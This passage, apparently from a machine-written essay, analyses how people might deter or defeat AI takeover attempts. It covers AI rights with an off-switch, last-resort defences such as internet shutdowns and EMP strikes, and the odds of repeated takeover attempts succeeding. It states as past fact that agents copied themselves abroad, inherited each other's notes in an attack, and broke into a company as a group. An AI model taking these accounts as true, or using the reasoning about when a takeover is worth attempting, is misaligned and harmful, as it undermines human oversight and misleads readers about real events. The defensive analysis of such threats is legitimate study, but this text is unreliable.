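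*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) discusses the worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. It argues that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety and follow a fair procedure, much as they do in human rights cases. But a court can take months over a case, and an agent like those in Palisade's tests can copy itself to several countries in an afternoon, so officials would need the power to suspend an AI before a hearing.

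AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) raises the question of whether companies could profit from AIs that have rights. An AI that owned its earnings could repay its developer only if the law or a contract let the developer keep a share. If that share was too small, companies would have less reason to build such AIs, and if it was too large, the AIs would have less reason to keep the peace.

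### Last resorts

People can also discourage an attempt by making it less likely to work. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined ways of fighting an AI that had already spread around the world. They included shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and using other AIs to hunt the rogue one. All of them could do great harm to the people they were meant to save, and none was sure to work.

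The harm an internet shutdown would cause weakens it as a threat, because an AI may doubt that people would go through with it. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had at least a 30 per cent chance of winning. Its chance is 40 per cent without a shutdown, and a shutdown would defeat half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If the AI were certain that people would shut down the internet, its chance would fall to 20 per cent and it wouldn't try. If it thought there was only a one-in-four chance that they would, its chance would be 35 per cent and it would go ahead. Less harmful defences, such as quickly isolating one data centre, may deter an AI better because people would be more willing to use them.

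### Fifty attempts

People have to stop every attempt, while a takeover has to succeed only once. If 50 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent. To keep the total below 10 per cent, people would have to hold each attempt to about one chance in 500.

An AI that valued coexistence at 0.3 wouldn't make an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success unless it misjudged its position. The 50 attempts would therefore have to come from AIs that were overconfident or had very little to lose. More patient AIs would make fewer attempts with better odds, but five independent attempts at 30 per cent each would still give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

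But failed attempts would probably change the defences. Suppose people learned enough from each failure to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, from 5 per cent to 4.5, then to 4.05, and so on. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would fall from 92 to about 40 per cent, and further attempts would hardly raise it. If people halved the chance after each failure, the overall chance would stay below 10 per cent.

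AIs could learn from failures too, as the agent that inherited another's notes in the Hugging Face attack shows. If each failure instead raised the next attempt's chance by a tenth, 20 attempts would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. A lot therefore depends on whether people or AIs learn faster. People have the advantage if they keep complete records and competing companies share them, but lose it if a company hides an incident or a failed attempt looks like an ordinary fault.

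Attempts may also share a weakness. If all 50 AIs relied on the same trick, and the trick had a 5 per cent chance of working, they would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of any success would be only 5 per cent. In a less extreme case, the world's defences might be equally likely to be sound, so that every attempt would fail, or poor, so that each attempt would have a 10 per cent chance. The average attempt would still have a 5 per cent chance, but the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 50 per cent. In this case, a long run of failures would be some evidence that the defences were sound.

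None of the countless attacks by computer viruses has led to a takeover, but almost none were attempts at one, so they can't show how often such an attempt would succeed. Researchers have had to rely on judgement because there has been no successful takeover to study.

Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, written in 2021 and published more widely in 2022, considers a case in which AIs with the wrong goals have already sought power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. It gives a 40 per cent chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. Carlsmith multiplied this by his estimates for the other steps and got about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent, which he could have done with or without changing the 40 per cent estimate.

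Those estimates came before any large group of agents had broken into a company together, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The 40 per cent also covers all attempts combined. It could come from ten independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each, or from a single attempt with a 40 per cent chance. In the second case, people would have no earlier failure to learn from.
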